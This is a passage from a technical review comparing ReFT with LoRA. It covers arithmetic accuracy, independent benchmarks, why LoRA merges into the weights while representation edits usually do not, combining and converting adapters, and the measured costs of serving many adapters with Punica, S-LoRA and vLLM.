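ReFT may have scored poorly on arithmetic in 2024 partly because it left the tokens of its long answers unedited. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They used rank-8 DiReFT to train the Llama 3.1 8B base model on worked GSM8K solutions. One version edited the whole prompt and the other edited every token, and they picked the best learning rate for each.

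Editing every token instead of only the prompt raised the adapter's score from 47.7% to 57.2%. This closed most of the gap with rank-8 LoRA, which scored 60.8% with about ten times as many parameters. With reinforcement learning, extending DiReFT's edits to the answer raised its score from 60.1% to 66.9%.

Raising the rank improved scores much less. In a separate set of GSM8K runs with prompt-only DiReFT, the best score was 54.4% at rank 8 and 55.2% at rank 64, so the adapter probably did not lack capacity. LoReFT again scored lower, reaching at most 51.1%. Together, these results support the suspicion that prompt-only editing caused much of the weakness in arithmetic. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues are more cautious and say they have no clear explanation for the GSM8K gap, partly because they did not see it consistently on the harder MATH problems.

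ReFT can therefore come close to LoRA on arithmetic if, like LoRA, it runs an adapter at every token. But it then loses one of its advantages, since the original method added no work while the model generated its answer.

### What a rival to LoRA has to beat

While ReFT still had its faults, other researchers were learning to get better results from LoRA. In September 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines published *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of when LoRA performs as well as training all the weights. They observe that fine-tuning data usually contains far less information than a large model's weights can hold, so a small adapter may be large enough to hold that information.

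The conditions in *LoRA Without Regret* are fairly easy to meet. The dataset should be small or medium-sized, LoRA should cover the MLP layers as well as attention, and the learning rate should be about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Very large batches hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and a higher rank does not solve this. In reinforcement learning, LoRA at rank 1 matched full fine-tuning on math problems, apparently because the reward for each attempt carries little information. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the study, adds that LoRA needs about 67% of the computing power of full fine-tuning.

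mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the experiments with Qwen3-4B, using 6,400 examples for its supervised training. LoRA again matched full fine-tuning with little data, and its best learning rate was again about ten times higher. However, lower ranks worked best with lower learning rates in supervised training, so LoRA's learning rates do not carry over perfectly between ranks either.

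These findings leave little room for another method to beat LoRA on accuracy. Adapters usually do no better than full fine-tuning, and a well-tuned LoRA may already match full fine-tuning on the small datasets where ReFT looked best. On large datasets, LoRA can do worse than full fine-tuning because its adapter has too little capacity, and an even smaller adapter is unlikely to help. If rank 1 is enough for reinforcement learning, LoRA adapters for it can also be about as small as the ones that made ReFT stand out. A new method would then need some other advantage, such as lower memory use or faster serving.

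By this standard, the LoRA baselines of 2024 may have been too weak, because they used a single learning rate in the reasoning tests and no MLP adapters in the instruction test. But none of the work considered here reruns the 2024 commonsense test with an equally well-tuned LoRA, so it is unknown whether LoReFT's lead of about three to six points would hold.

### Tests by other groups

In *HEFT* (2025), Brennen Hill of the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran a small outside test of LoReFT. He trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 9,427 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short Wikipedia passages, and tested it on another 3,270. He tried rank-8 LoRA on the model's linear layers, rank-4 LoReFT at a single layer, and a combination in which he trained LoRA first, added it to the weights, and then trained LoReFT on the result.

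| Method | Passes over the data | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 20 | 83.36% | 2 h 19 min |
| LoRA | 20 | 85.05% | 6 h 52 min |
| LoRA, then LoReFT | 3 + 3 | 85.17% | 1 h 23 min |
| LoRA, then LoReFT | 20 + 20 | 85.47% | 9 h 11 min |

Hill presents the short combined run as evidence that the methods strengthen each other. The table cannot show this, because it has no run with three passes of LoRA alone. LoRA may have reached 85% after three passes and gained nothing from the other seventeen. The combined run's lead over LoRA is also only 0.12 points, or about four questions.

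LoReFT came within 1.7 points of LoRA in a third of the training time. Its adapter had 32,772 parameters, and LoRA on all seven matrices of every layer would have about 600 times as many. But the task called for one-word answers, which suit ReFT. The run is also a weak test of LoReFT's limits, because it used one edit at one layer, while the configuration behind the 2024 reasoning scores edited every layer.

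Broader benchmarks have mostly tested other methods. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 27 datasets covering language understanding, math and code, using Llama 3 8B Instruct. It included LoRA and IA³, which rescales some of the model's internal activations, but no form of ReFT. The team chose methods that researchers already used widely or often took as baselines, so a little-used method was unlikely to be included.

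Even if Belanec and colleagues had included ReFT, their setup would probably have put it at a disadvantage, because they used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method unless they specified otherwise. In the Tülu-3 runs on the 1B model, rank-8 DiReFT had a loss of 0.852 at the nearest rate that Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tried, compared with 0.813 at its best rate. The gap was much smaller for rank-8 LoRA, which had a loss of 0.803 at the nearest rate and 0.792 at its best. On the 8B model, however, LoRA's training broke down at 0.001, where DiReFT still worked well, so the choice of a shared learning rate can determine which method ranks higher.

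Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) points out that almost every new fine-tuning method comes with a paper in which it beats LoRA, and that researchers have an incentive to tune their own method harder than its competitors. Hugging Face therefore ran many methods with the same base model, data, code and hardware. It recorded test scores, memory use, running time, adapter size and how much the model forgot.

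In the language test, the models learned from MetaMathQA, a set of math questions with worked solutions, and then answered GSM8K questions. The base model was Llama 3.2 3B. The results that the post gives in full are:

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Lily | 54.9% | 25.6 GB |
| LoRA with rank-stabilized scaling | 53.2% | 22.6 GB |
| Ordinary LoRA | 48.1% | 22.5 GB |
| BEFT | 32.9% | 20.2 GB |

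Rank-stabilized LoRA uses a factor of 1/√r instead of ordinary LoRA's 1/r, a change much like the repair to ReFT. It scored 5.1 points higher than ordinary LoRA with almost no extra memory. Several of LoReFT's 2024 leads were about that size, so there is good reason to check how carefully the LoRA baseline was tuned before crediting a new method with a gain.

LoRA lost more clearly in the image test. Hugging Face trained FLUX.2-klein-base-4B, an image generator, to draw a particular cat toy in new scenes, and scored how closely the pictures resembled held-out photographs. OFT, which applies rotations to the weights, scored higher than LoRA (0.708 against 0.697) and used less memory (9.01 GB against 9.97 GB).

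The post names no ReFT method in either test. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods* describes the benchmark as covering most of the methods implemented in the PEFT library, and anyone can contribute new settings for them. Hugging Face acknowledges that its choice of settings may favor some methods. Still, Lily, the most accurate method it reports on the language test, scored only 1.7 points above rank-stabilized LoRA and needed 3 GB more memory.

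## Why LoRA merges into the weights and representation edits usually do not

When two methods reach similar accuracy, people may choose between them based on the work that remains after training. A user can add a finished LoRA adapter to the base weights and get an ordinary model, but a ReFT adapter usually has to run alongside the model every time someone uses it. This difference follows from the two methods' formulas.

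### Adding LoRA to the weights

LoRA's adapted output is the sum of two terms that multiply the same input, so a single matrix can do the work of both:

Wx + αBAx = (W + αBA)x

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), B is the column (1, 2), A is the row (1, −1), and α is 0.5. For the input x = (3, 1), the frozen matrix gives Wx = (7, 3). The adapter computes Ax = 2 and then αBAx = (1, 2), so the total is (8, 5). The product αBA has the rows (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1). Adding it to W gives a matrix with the rows (2.5, 0.5) and (1, 2), which also turns (3, 1) into (8, 5).

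A merged model takes no more computation to run than the base model. Hu, Shen and colleagues list this as an advantage over older adapters, which slow the model down by inserting new layers. Oumi, an open-source training platform, describes its merged output as a standard Hugging Face Transformers model that is no longer a PEFT model. Any inference engine that runs the base model can therefore run the merged one, even if it doesn't support LoRA. Merging also lets a user train in stages, as Hill did when he merged LoRA into the weights before training LoReFT.

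The main drawback of merging is storage, because every merged model is a full-size copy. But merging is easy to reverse. Oumi's software keeps a copy of the adapter in a subfolder, and subtracting αBA from the merged weights restores the original weights apart from rounding errors.

### Trying the same with LoReFT

At a single token, LoReFT looks just as easy to merge. Its formula multiplies out to

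h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) = Mh + c

with M = I + Rᵀ(W − R) and c = Rᵀb. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and W is LoReFT's own small matrix again. DiReFT has the same form, with M = I + W₂ᵀW₁ and c = W₂ᵀb.

In two dimensions, with R = (0.6, 0.8), W = (1, 0), b = 2 and h = (1, 1), the old coordinate Rh is 1.4 and the new one, Wh + b, is 3. The edit adds the difference of 1.6 along R and gives h′ = (1.96, 2.28). The merged form, Mh + c, gives the same result when M has rows (1.24, −0.48) and (0.32, 0.36) and c = (1.2, 1.6). A linear layer with a bias also multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, so the form of the edit does not prevent merging.

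One obstacle to merging is that a weight matrix applies to every token, while the 2024 adapters edited only a few tokens at each end of the prompt. Merging M would also change the middle of the prompt and every token of the answer, so the merged model would differ from the trained one.

Wu, Arora and colleagues regard this selectivity as the main reason not to class ReFT with other parameter-efficient methods, whose general description doesn't include time or sequence. They hope later versions will edit, for example, the first token in early layers and the last token in later ones. This would make ReFT more flexible but even less like anything a weight matrix can do.

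The other obstacle is that the residual stream is a running sum, which no single matrix produces. This remains a problem even if the edit covers every token, as it does in the main 2026 comparisons by Lanpouthakoun and colleagues. Suppose that in one coordinate the earlier layers contribute 10, the current layer adds 2, and the edit doubles the total to 24. Doubling the current layer's output weights gives only 14, because the 10 passes through the skip connection, which has no weights in this layer.

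Merging M into the next layer does not work either. One could multiply M into the matrices that layer applies to the stream (ignoring the normalization step that comes first), but the unedited h would still reach all the later layers. Their matrices would have to apply M only to the part of the sum that existed before the edit, and they cannot separate that part because their input is the total.

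Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in an appendix, explaining that ReFT must hook its edits into the model's computation while LoRA need not. Earlier in the paper, they criticize older adapters for being hard to fold into the weights. ReFT has the same weakness, although editing only the prompt makes it less of a problem.

### The edits that do merge

Some representation edits can still merge into the weights. The cases below follow from the algebra, but the ReFT experiments did not test them.

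The simplest edit adds a constant vector c to the hidden state h at every token. The output of the MLP down matrix is the last thing a layer adds to the residual stream, so giving that matrix a bias of c has exactly the same effect. LLaMA models have no bias there, so the model file would need an extra vector of 4,096 numbers for each edited layer, and the inference engine would need to accept it. Activation addition, a method for steering a model's behavior, makes this kind of edit. It takes the difference between a model's hidden states on two contrasting prompts and adds a multiple of it at every position in a layer.

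LoReFT reduces to a constant edit only when W equals R, which makes M the identity and removes the part of the edit that depends on the input. Without that part, LLaMA-7B scored much lower on arithmetic, and Wu, Arora and colleagues found a similar gap on the 13B model (39.5 without it, 49.6 with it). Those runs edited only prompt tokens, whereas a merged bias would apply to every token, so the scores are only a rough guide to what a merged bias could achieve.

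A less obvious case is an M that never changes a vector's length, which means that it only rotates or reflects. The stream after a given layer is the token's starting vector e plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP parts so far, so that

M(e + o₁ + … + oₙ) = Me + Mo₁ + … + Moₙ

One can therefore multiply M into the embedding table, which supplies the starting vectors, and into every matrix that writes to the stream up to that point. The stream is then already edited when it gets there. The earlier layers would now read altered vectors, so one also has to multiply the inverse of M into their reading matrices to undo the change.

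Length matters because a LLaMA layer divides the stream vector by its root-mean-square size before reading it. (The layer also multiplies each entry by a trained number, but this step can be folded into the reading matrices beforehand.) If M stretches some vectors and shrinks others, the division destroys information needed to undo M. The repair is exact when M preserves length, because the division then has the same effect with or without M. SliceGPT, a method for shrinking language models, relies on the same invariance when it rotates the stream and then deletes its least useful directions.

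Ordinary LoReFT almost never meets this condition. The edit leaves everything outside its subspace unchanged, so the total length stays the same only if the new coordinates Wh are always as long as the old coordinates Rh. That requires W = QR, where Q is a rotation or reflection of r coordinates. At rank 1 the only choices are W = R, which does nothing, and W = −R, which flips one coordinate's sign. In the example above, Mh is (0.76, 0.68), which is shorter than h. LoReFT trains W freely so that the new coordinates can depend on anything in the hidden state, and its training does not push W towards the form QR.

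### Combining several adapters

Because LoRA adapters are changes to weights, users can also do arithmetic with them. The simplest operation is multiplying one adapter by a number m between 0 and 1. This gives W + mαBA, which lies on the straight line between the base weights and the fully adapted ones. Hugging Face's *Helper methods* page equates this with wise-ft, a technique for averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, and says the rescaling can help when the model is used on data that differ from its training data.

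With two adapters, a user can add a weighted sum of both changes:

W + λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each adapter and absorb its scaling constant. The combined change can also remain a LoRA adapter. Placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices reproduces the sum exactly, but the ranks add up, so two rank-8 adapters become one of rank 16. Adding the matrices separately keeps the rank at 8 but gives a different result, because (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) also contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. Neither adapter learned these cross terms, and they have no reason to help with either task.

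An exact sum can also work badly. If one adapter raises a weight by 0.4 and the other lowers it by 0.5, the sum lowers it by 0.1, which suits neither task. TIES, a method for combining fine-tuned models, is meant to limit such conflicts. It discards the smallest changes in each model, picks the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. Here it would keep the −0.5 and drop the 0.4, which favors the second task at the expense of the first.

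DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90% of each adapter's changes and multiplies the rest by ten, the average change stays the same, but two adapters both keep their changes for only about 1% of weights. Both methods work on individual entries of the full matrix, so their result generally no longer has low rank. This doesn't matter if the result is merged into the weights, but a user who wants a small adapter must compress it again.

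Neither method solves the deeper problem that each adapter was trained on the hidden states of its own version of the model. Once the adapters are combined, every layer receives inputs that both have altered, and their changes may interact badly even if they never modify the same weight.

*ReFT* instead proposes giving each skill its own directions in the hidden state. Wu, Arora and colleagues split the eight directions of a rank-8 LoReFT edit on LLaMA-7B into two groups of four. They trained one group on 1,000 English sentence openings with German continuations, and the other on 1,000 instructions with English answers. A label on each example determined which group it updated. Training took less than ten minutes on one GPU, and they did not tune the settings. They then switched on both groups to see whether the model would answer instructions in German, which neither group had learned on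 its own.

This design is appealing because the rows of R are orthonormal. The two groups of directions are at right angles, so setting the coordinates in one group cannot overwrite those in the other. Two LoRA adapters have no such guarantee. However, the separation holds only where the edit takes place. Each group's new coordinates depend on the whole hidden state, and later layers can mix the results.

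The evidence is two questions with sample answers. When asked how to reduce air pollution, the model with only the German group produced a fragment saying that the air is made clean. With only the instruction group, it wrote a list of suggestions in English, and with both groups it wrote a list in German with some grammatical errors. When asked how to kill a Linux process, the model with only the German group already named the right command, in German, so the combined answer is less impressive. Wu, Arora and colleagues call the findings encouraging and initial, and they give no scores and no comparison with combined LoRA adapters.

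The experiment also trained both groups in one run, inside a single R whose rows stayed orthonormal throughout, so it avoided the hardest part of the problem, combining separately trained edits. People often combine LoRA adapters that strangers trained independently. Two LoReFT edits trained that way would have separate R matrices, with no guarantee that the rows of one were orthogonal to the rows of the other. Training on related tasks may well find related directions, even though random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The formal definition of ReFT also forbids two edits at the same layer and token, so users would need an extra rule for applying both. DiReFT, which did better in the 2026 tests, does not keep its rows orthonormal, so orthogonality is not guaranteed even within one adapter.

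### Converting other adapters to LoRA format

In its June 2026 post, Hugging Face announced that the PEFT library could now convert some other adapters into LoRA adapters, so that people could train with whichever method suits them and then use the result in software that accepts only LoRA. Hugging Face's *FEAT Convert non-LoRA PEFT adapters to LoRA*, the code change that added the feature, explains how the conversion works and its drawbacks.

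The software calculates the total change that the adapter makes to each weight matrix. It then applies singular value decomposition, which splits the change into a sum of orthogonal rank-1 matrices, each with a number that measures its size. The software keeps the r largest, which give the closest rank-r approximation in squared error, and stores them as the B and A of a LoRA adapter. The procedure needs no training data. *Post-Hoc Adapter Compression* (2025) extracts a LoRA adapter from a fully fine-tuned model by applying the same decomposition to the difference between the model's weights before and after training.

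A user can choose one rank for the whole model or let it vary by layer. To let it vary, the user sets a threshold, and each layer keeps enough pieces for their sizes to reach that share of the total. If the sizes in one layer are 6, 3 and 1, a threshold of 0.6 keeps only the first piece and a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first two.

Hugging Face tested the conversion on its MetaMathQA benchmark:

| LoRA rank after conversion | Parameters | Accuracy | Change in points |
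|---|---|---|---|
| Original adapter, before conversion | 18.4 million | 41.85% | – |
| 8 | 2.3 million | 37.60% | −4.25 |
| 16 | 4.6 million | 38.89% | −2.96 |
| 32 | 9.2 million | 40.11% | −1.74 |
| 64 | 18.4 million | 39.20% | −2.65 |
| Varies by layer, threshold 0.5 | 4.8 million | 40.18% | −1.67 |

The documentation calls the original adapter LoHa in one place and LoKr in another. The adapter's parameter count suggests that it is LoHa, which multiplies two low-rank matrices entry by entry. The product can have a much higher rank than either matrix, so a low-rank LoRA adapter can only approximate it. The rank-64 approximation should be closer than the rank-32 one, but it scored lower, which suggests that differences of about a point are mostly noise.

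Comparing the converted adapter with one trained as LoRA from the start is more useful for choosing a method. Ordinary LoRA scored 48.1% on the same benchmark, well above this adapter's score even before conversion. The image test in the June post raises a similar problem. Hugging Face converted an adapter made with GraLoRA, a variant of LoRA, and its similarity score fell from 0.702 to 0.694. The post fairly calls these scores virtually identical, but ordinary LoRA scored 0.697 in the benchmark. If the two tests used the same setup, the conversion erased GraLoRA's small lead.

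The same tool can shrink LoRA adapters, with better results. Compressing a rank-64 adapter to rank 32 lowered its score only from 52.92% to 51.48%. Hugging Face notes that training directly at rank 32 gave 48.22%. However, the rank-64 adapter used rank-stabilized scaling, and 48.22% is close to the score of ordinary LoRA, so a difference in scaling may explain much of the gap. Compressing to rank 8 lowered the score by 9.55 points.

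None of this helps with an ordinary ReFT adapter. The converter handles only linear layers, and it normally requires a method that adds a change to existing weights. ReFT edits the residual stream and leaves the weights unchanged, so there is no weight change to decompose, and comparing the weights before and after training would show no difference.

The algebra does allow a partial conversion. Let D be the MLP down matrix of the edited layer and z its input, so that the layer's last addition to the stream is Dz. Applying M to this addition alone gives

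MDz = Dz + Rᵀ(W − R)Dz

The second term is a LoRA update of rank r, with B = Rᵀ, A = (W − R)D and α = 1. It edits only what the MLP has just added, not what was already in the stream, like the doubling that gave 14 instead of 24. It also applies to every token and leaves out the constant c. We don't know how much of the adapter's effect would remain, since neither the 2024 paper nor Hugging Face's tests cover this case.

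If the edit had applied to Dz at every token during training, the weight update would be exact and the constant could become a bias. But the method would then be a restricted form of LoRA on one matrix. ReFT differs from LoRA because it edits the whole running sum, often only at chosen tokens, and this is also why it cannot merge. A user could train a new LoRA adapter to imitate the ReFT model, but training LoRA directly on the task would usually be simpler.

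### Whether merging matters when edits touch only the prompt

A defender of ReFT could reply that an adapter this small hardly needs merging. Wu, Arora and colleagues point out that editing only the prompt's representations adds a fixed amount of computation, and only during prefill.

LoReFT edits require little computation. A rank-8 edit on LLaMA-7B takes about 98,000 multiplications. The largest configuration in the search for the reasoning benchmarks edited 22 positions in all 32 layers, which takes about 69 million multiplications per prompt at this rank. That is about 1% of the 6.7 billion or so needed to run a single token through the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds for ten edits, far longer than this calculation should take. Most of that time was probably overhead in the software that inserts the edits, which better engineering could reduce.

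So prompt-only ReFT loses little speed by not merging, but it is less convenient to use. To use a saved adapter with the *pyreft* software, a user must load the base model and then the adapter beside it. In Stanford NLP's example, the user's code also finds the position of the last prompt token and passes it in when generating an answer. An inference engine would have to do the same for every request in a batch of prompts with different lengths. The calculation is trivial, but somebody has to write and maintain the code for it, whereas a merged LoRA model runs on existing code.

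The reply is also weaker for tasks such as arithmetic, where DiReFT did better with edits throughout the answer. Users of ReFT may have to choose between the version that needs less compute and the more accurate one, while merged LoRA changes every token with no extra compute.

Merging loses its value when one machine has to serve many adapters. A merged model contains only one adapter or one fixed combination, so a company with an adapter for each of its hundreds of customers would have to keep hundreds of full models in memory or keep swapping them. Loading the base model once and keeping the adapters separate would work better. LoRA then needs extra multiplications for every token, so it loses the speed advantage that merging gave it over ReFT.

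## Measured costs of serving many adapters at once

When LoRA adapters are left unmerged, their serving speed, like that of ReFT adapters, depends on how well the inference engine can batch requests for different adapters. Engineers mostly solved this problem for LoRA in 2023. In 2026, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues found that ReFT could be about twice as fast as LoRA under these conditions, but most of that speedup can also be achieved with LoRA.

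### Why merged models waste the GPU

During decode, a GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory to produce the next token, about 13.5 gigabytes for LLaMA-7B. Batching lets a server read the weights once to produce a token for each of many requests. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that going from one request to 32 lengthened a decode step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short sequences, and from 17 to 34 milliseconds for longer ones. Longer sequences benefit less because the GPU must also read each request's own KV cache, the stored results from earlier tokens that attention needs.

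Requests can share a read only if they use the same weights. Thirty-two requests for 32 merged models need 32 separate reads, and the GPU has to hold 32 full copies. LoRA's inventors suggested keeping one copy and switching tasks by subtracting one adapter and adding the next, but the GPU still could not process requests for different adapters together. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of switching with running the adapters unmerged. Merging was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two, mainly because the GPU was partly idle during each switch.

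### Punica and S-LoRA

The alternative is to leave every adapter unmerged and split the calculation in two. For request i, with its own matrices Aᵢ and Bᵢ, the output is

Wxᵢ + αBᵢAᵢxᵢ

The first term uses the same W for every request, so the GPU can compute it for the whole batch at once. This term also requires far more computation than the second. The second term differs between requests, and standard software handles it inefficiently. The software can either loop through the adapters, which gives the GPU many tiny jobs, or first copy all the matrices into one block, which moves a lot of extra data.

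Chen and colleagues wrote a new kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, to compute this second term. It places requests for the same adapter next to each other in a group, reads each adapter directly from where it is stored, and processes all the groups in parallel. It runs once for the A matrices and once for the B matrices.

With rank-16 adapters on all the weight matrices and one A100 GPU, Punica generated 1,044 tokens per second from a 7B model, regardless of how the requests were spread over adapters. vLLM, which did not support LoRA at the time, generated 1,140 when it ran the base model alone. On a 70B model spread over eight GPUs, Punica generated 441 to 446 tokens per second, while vLLM generated 21 to 25 when requests needed different models, because it could hardly batch them. Chen and colleagues report twelve times the throughput overall, with two extra milliseconds per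 token. Much of that gain reflects a comparison with systems that were not designed to serve many adapters, but the small gap between Punica and an adapter-free model is still impressive.

Punica dealt with computation and S-LoRA with storage. A GPU's memory is too small for thousands of adapters, so S-LoRA kept them all in the server's main memory and copied over only those the current batch needed. Punica estimated that copying a whole adapter takes about two milliseconds, compared with around 30 milliseconds for a decode step. S-LoRA hides part of the delay by fetching adapters for queued requests early.

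The harder problem was fragmentation. Adapters of different ranks and KV caches of different lengths constantly enter and leave GPU memory, leaving gaps too small to reuse. Sheng and colleagues noticed that both consist of rows as wide as the model's hidden state. They divided the free memory into pages of that width, so a KV cache tensor for 100 tokens takes 100 pages and a rank-8 adapter matrix takes eight. Any free page can then hold a row from either an adapter or a KV cache. LMSYS (2023), the research organization that announced S-LoRA, explains that they also adapted Punica's kernel for decoding so that one batch could mix adapters of different ranks.

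They compared the system with separate merged models in vLLM and with a simple server built on the PEFT library, using LLaMA-7B, rank-8 adapters and one A100. The results are in requests per second:

| Adapters available | S-LoRA | Merged models in vLLM | PEFT library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
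| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

S-LoRA's throughput fell by only about 5% when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. The number in use at any moment depends on the batch size, not the size of the collection, so the overhead soon stops growing. Storing 2,000 merged copies of the model would take about 27 terabytes.

vLLM took up both ideas almost at once. *Add multi-LoRA support* (Yard1, 2023), a code change that the project accepted in January 2024, mixes adapters in one batch "in a similar fashion to the S-LoRA/punica projects". It reads adapters in the PEFT library's format and moves them from disk to main memory to a fixed number of slots on the GPU. In the current code, vLLM frees a slot by removing the adapter that has gone unused for longest, and the part that runs LoRA on GPUs still names the Punica paper as its basis. LoRA therefore had efficient multi-adapter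 serving in a major engine a few months before the first ReFT preprint appeared.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide to cost

An adapter's matrices are tiny beside the model's, but they still slow it down because a GPU calculates much faster than it reads memory. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so memory speed limits any calculation with fewer operations per byte. This ratio of operations to bytes is called arithmetic intensity.

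Lanpouthakoun and colleagues give the ratio for LoRA's first multiplication, which reduces an input to r numbers. Suppose b tokens share one adapter of rank r in a model of width d. The calculation takes 2bdr operations. At two bytes per number, the GPU moves 2bd bytes of inputs, 2dr bytes for the matrix and 2br bytes of results. The ratio is

2bdr / (2bd + 2dr + 2br) = 1 / (1/r + 1/b + 1/d)

For r = 16, b = 32 and d = 4,096, that means 4,194,304 operations and 394,240 bytes, or about 10.6 operations per byte. The GPU runs at less than 4% of its potential speed. DiReFT's first multiplication has the same form, so it also leaves most of the GPU's speed unused.

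Even this example is generous, because all 32 tokens use the same adapter. If each needs its own, the GPU has to read 32 matrices instead of one, and the ratio falls to 0.94. The same formula also gives the ratio for one of the model's own square matrices, with r replaced by 4,096:

| Multiplication | Tokens processed together | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own matrix, prefill | 2,048 | 1,024 |
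| Model's own matrix, decode | 32 | 31.5 |
| Rank-16 adapter, prefill | 2,048 | 15.8 |
| Rank-16 adapter, decode, one shared adapter | 32 | 10.6 |
| Rank-16 adapter, decode, 32 adapters | 32 | 0.94 |

An adapter's ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic can never exceed its rank, so a long prompt does not make the adapter's own arithmetic efficient. The adapter still adds little time to prefill, because the engine reads it once for the whole prompt, while the model's own multiplications keep the GPU busy for much longer. During decode, the engine must read the adapter again for every new token. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, an adapter that acts everywhere runs about 1,000 more times than one that acts only on the prompt.

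An adapter's parameter count doesn't indicate how often the engine must run it, and the older measurements show that the count is a weak guide to serving speed even when that frequency stays the same. Chen and colleagues timed their kernel on 64 requests with 64 different adapters. It took 72 microseconds at rank 8 and 118 at rank 64, so eight times the parameters increased the time by a factor of about 1.6. When requests shared adapters, rank made almost no difference. When Sheng and colleagues ran 2,000 adapters with ranks from 8 to 64, throughput was only 12% lower than with the rank-8 set, although the adapters were nearly four times as large on average. The small parameter count that made ReFT famous in 2024 is therefore little reason to expect faster serving.

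### Adapters that act only on the prompt

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues switched the adapter off after the model had processed the prompt. Prefill-only DiReFT edits the residual stream at every prompt token, and prefill-only LoRA applies its weight changes only at those tokens. The frozen base model then generates the answer, and the adapter affects it only through the altered KV cache. Since every request uses the same weights during decoding, the engine can batch requests as if there were no adapters.

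To measure the effect, they built a modified copy, or fork, of vLLM. ReFT needed several changes:

- A new version of each transformer layer runs the original layer and then adds the edit to the residual stream.
- vLLM records a layer's GPU operations in advance and replays them, so the layer cannot decide during a run which tokens to edit. The fork works this out beforehand and writes the answer to a fixed place in memory, where the recorded operations can read it. It skips this step when the batch contains no prompt tokens.
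- LoReFT's orthonormal matrix is expensive to compute, so the fork computes it once and stores it.
- Each request can name its own ReFT adapter, and the fork moves adapters between main memory and the GPU as vLLM does for LoRA.
- During reinforcement learning, the training program can send updated adapters to the running engine without a restart.

LoRA already had most of this, so users needed only a new setting on each request to limit the adapter to the prompt, and the code to apply it. The fork works with Llama and Qwen2 models on a single machine. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues had not tested it with some common ways of speeding up or distributing generation, and they expect other model families to need more work.

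For the speed test they repeated Punica's benchmark with up to 512 adapters, chosen at random for each request. At most 32 requests ran at once and at most 32 adapters were on the GPU. The smaller models ran on one H100 and Llama 3.1 70B on four. The table shows throughput relative to ordinary LoRA in vLLM, which acts on every token:

| Model | Prefill-only LoRA | Prefill-only DiReFT | DiReFT's lead over prefill-only LoRA |
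|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.63 | 2.39 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.83 | 2.21 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.87 | 1.90 | 2% |

On the 70B model, almost all of the gain comes from restricting the adapter to the prompt, which a LoRA user can do without changing methods. Switching to DiReFT helps more on small models, possibly because it adds one edit per layer where LoRA adds an update to each of seven matrices, and this overhead matters more when the model itself is fast. But large models are more expensive to serve, and on them ReFT has almost no speed advantage over LoRA restricted to the prompt.

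The LoRA adapters had rank 1 and the DiReFT adapters rank 8. This difference probably matters less than it seems to, since vLLM reserved room for rank 8 in both cases. But the figures compare these two configurations, not the two methods at equal rank or equal accuracy.

### How far the speed figures carry over

Memory traffic explains only part of LoRA's slowdown. With 32 adapters, all held on the GPU, prefill-only DiReFT ran Llama 3.1 8B at 1.93 times the speed of ordinary LoRA and close to the 3,606 tokens per second of the model without adapters. Ordinary LoRA must therefore have run at about half the adapter-free speed. But a LoRA adapter padded to rank 8 takes up about 42 megabytes on this model, so 32 of them take up about 1.3 gigabytes. The engine already reads 16 gigabytes of base weights at every step, so reading the adapters too should add less than a tenth to that.

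The rest is probably overhead from starting and coordinating many small operations, which an engine can reduce. In 2023, Chen and colleagues lost only 8% compared with an adapter-free model, even though they used higher ranks. They used a slower GPU and different software, and a fixed delay is a smaller share of the total time when everything else takes longer. Still, the comparison suggests that part of the 2026 gain reflects vLLM's LoRA code and could shrink as that code improves. ReFT's edits ran without custom kernels, so they may have room to improve too.

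The requests also suited the new approach unusually well. In the distribution that Lanpouthakoun and colleagues describe, the typical prompt has about 17 tokens and the average answer about 1,000, so nearly all of the work is decode, where a prefill-only adapter adds no overhead. By comparison, the real requests that Sheng and colleagues sampled from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out language models, averaged 85 prompt tokens and 165 answer tokens. A service that summarizes long documents would have an even larger share of prompt tokens and would probably gain less.

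The overhead of serving ordinary LoRA also depends on how popular each adapter is. When all 512 adapters are equally likely to be requested, almost every request in a batch needs a different one. S-LoRA's tests assumed that a few adapters would be much more popular than the rest, which reduces the overhead because requests for the same adapter can share reads.

These are also results from ReFT's own research group, in its own fork. The work considered here includes no outside replication.

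### The cost in quality

A prefill-only adapter has less influence on the answer, and the question is how much accuracy this costs. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues trained matching pairs of adapters, one acting only on the prompt and the other on every token. In supervised training the prompt-only version usually had a higher loss. Their abstract says that a higher rank can compensate for this at almost no cost in speed, but their LoRA results do not bear this out:

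| Model and training data | Rank 1, every token | Rank 1, prompt only | Rank 64, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Tülu-3 | 0.805 | 0.823 | 0.815 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Tülu-3 | 0.624 | 0.633 | 0.629 |
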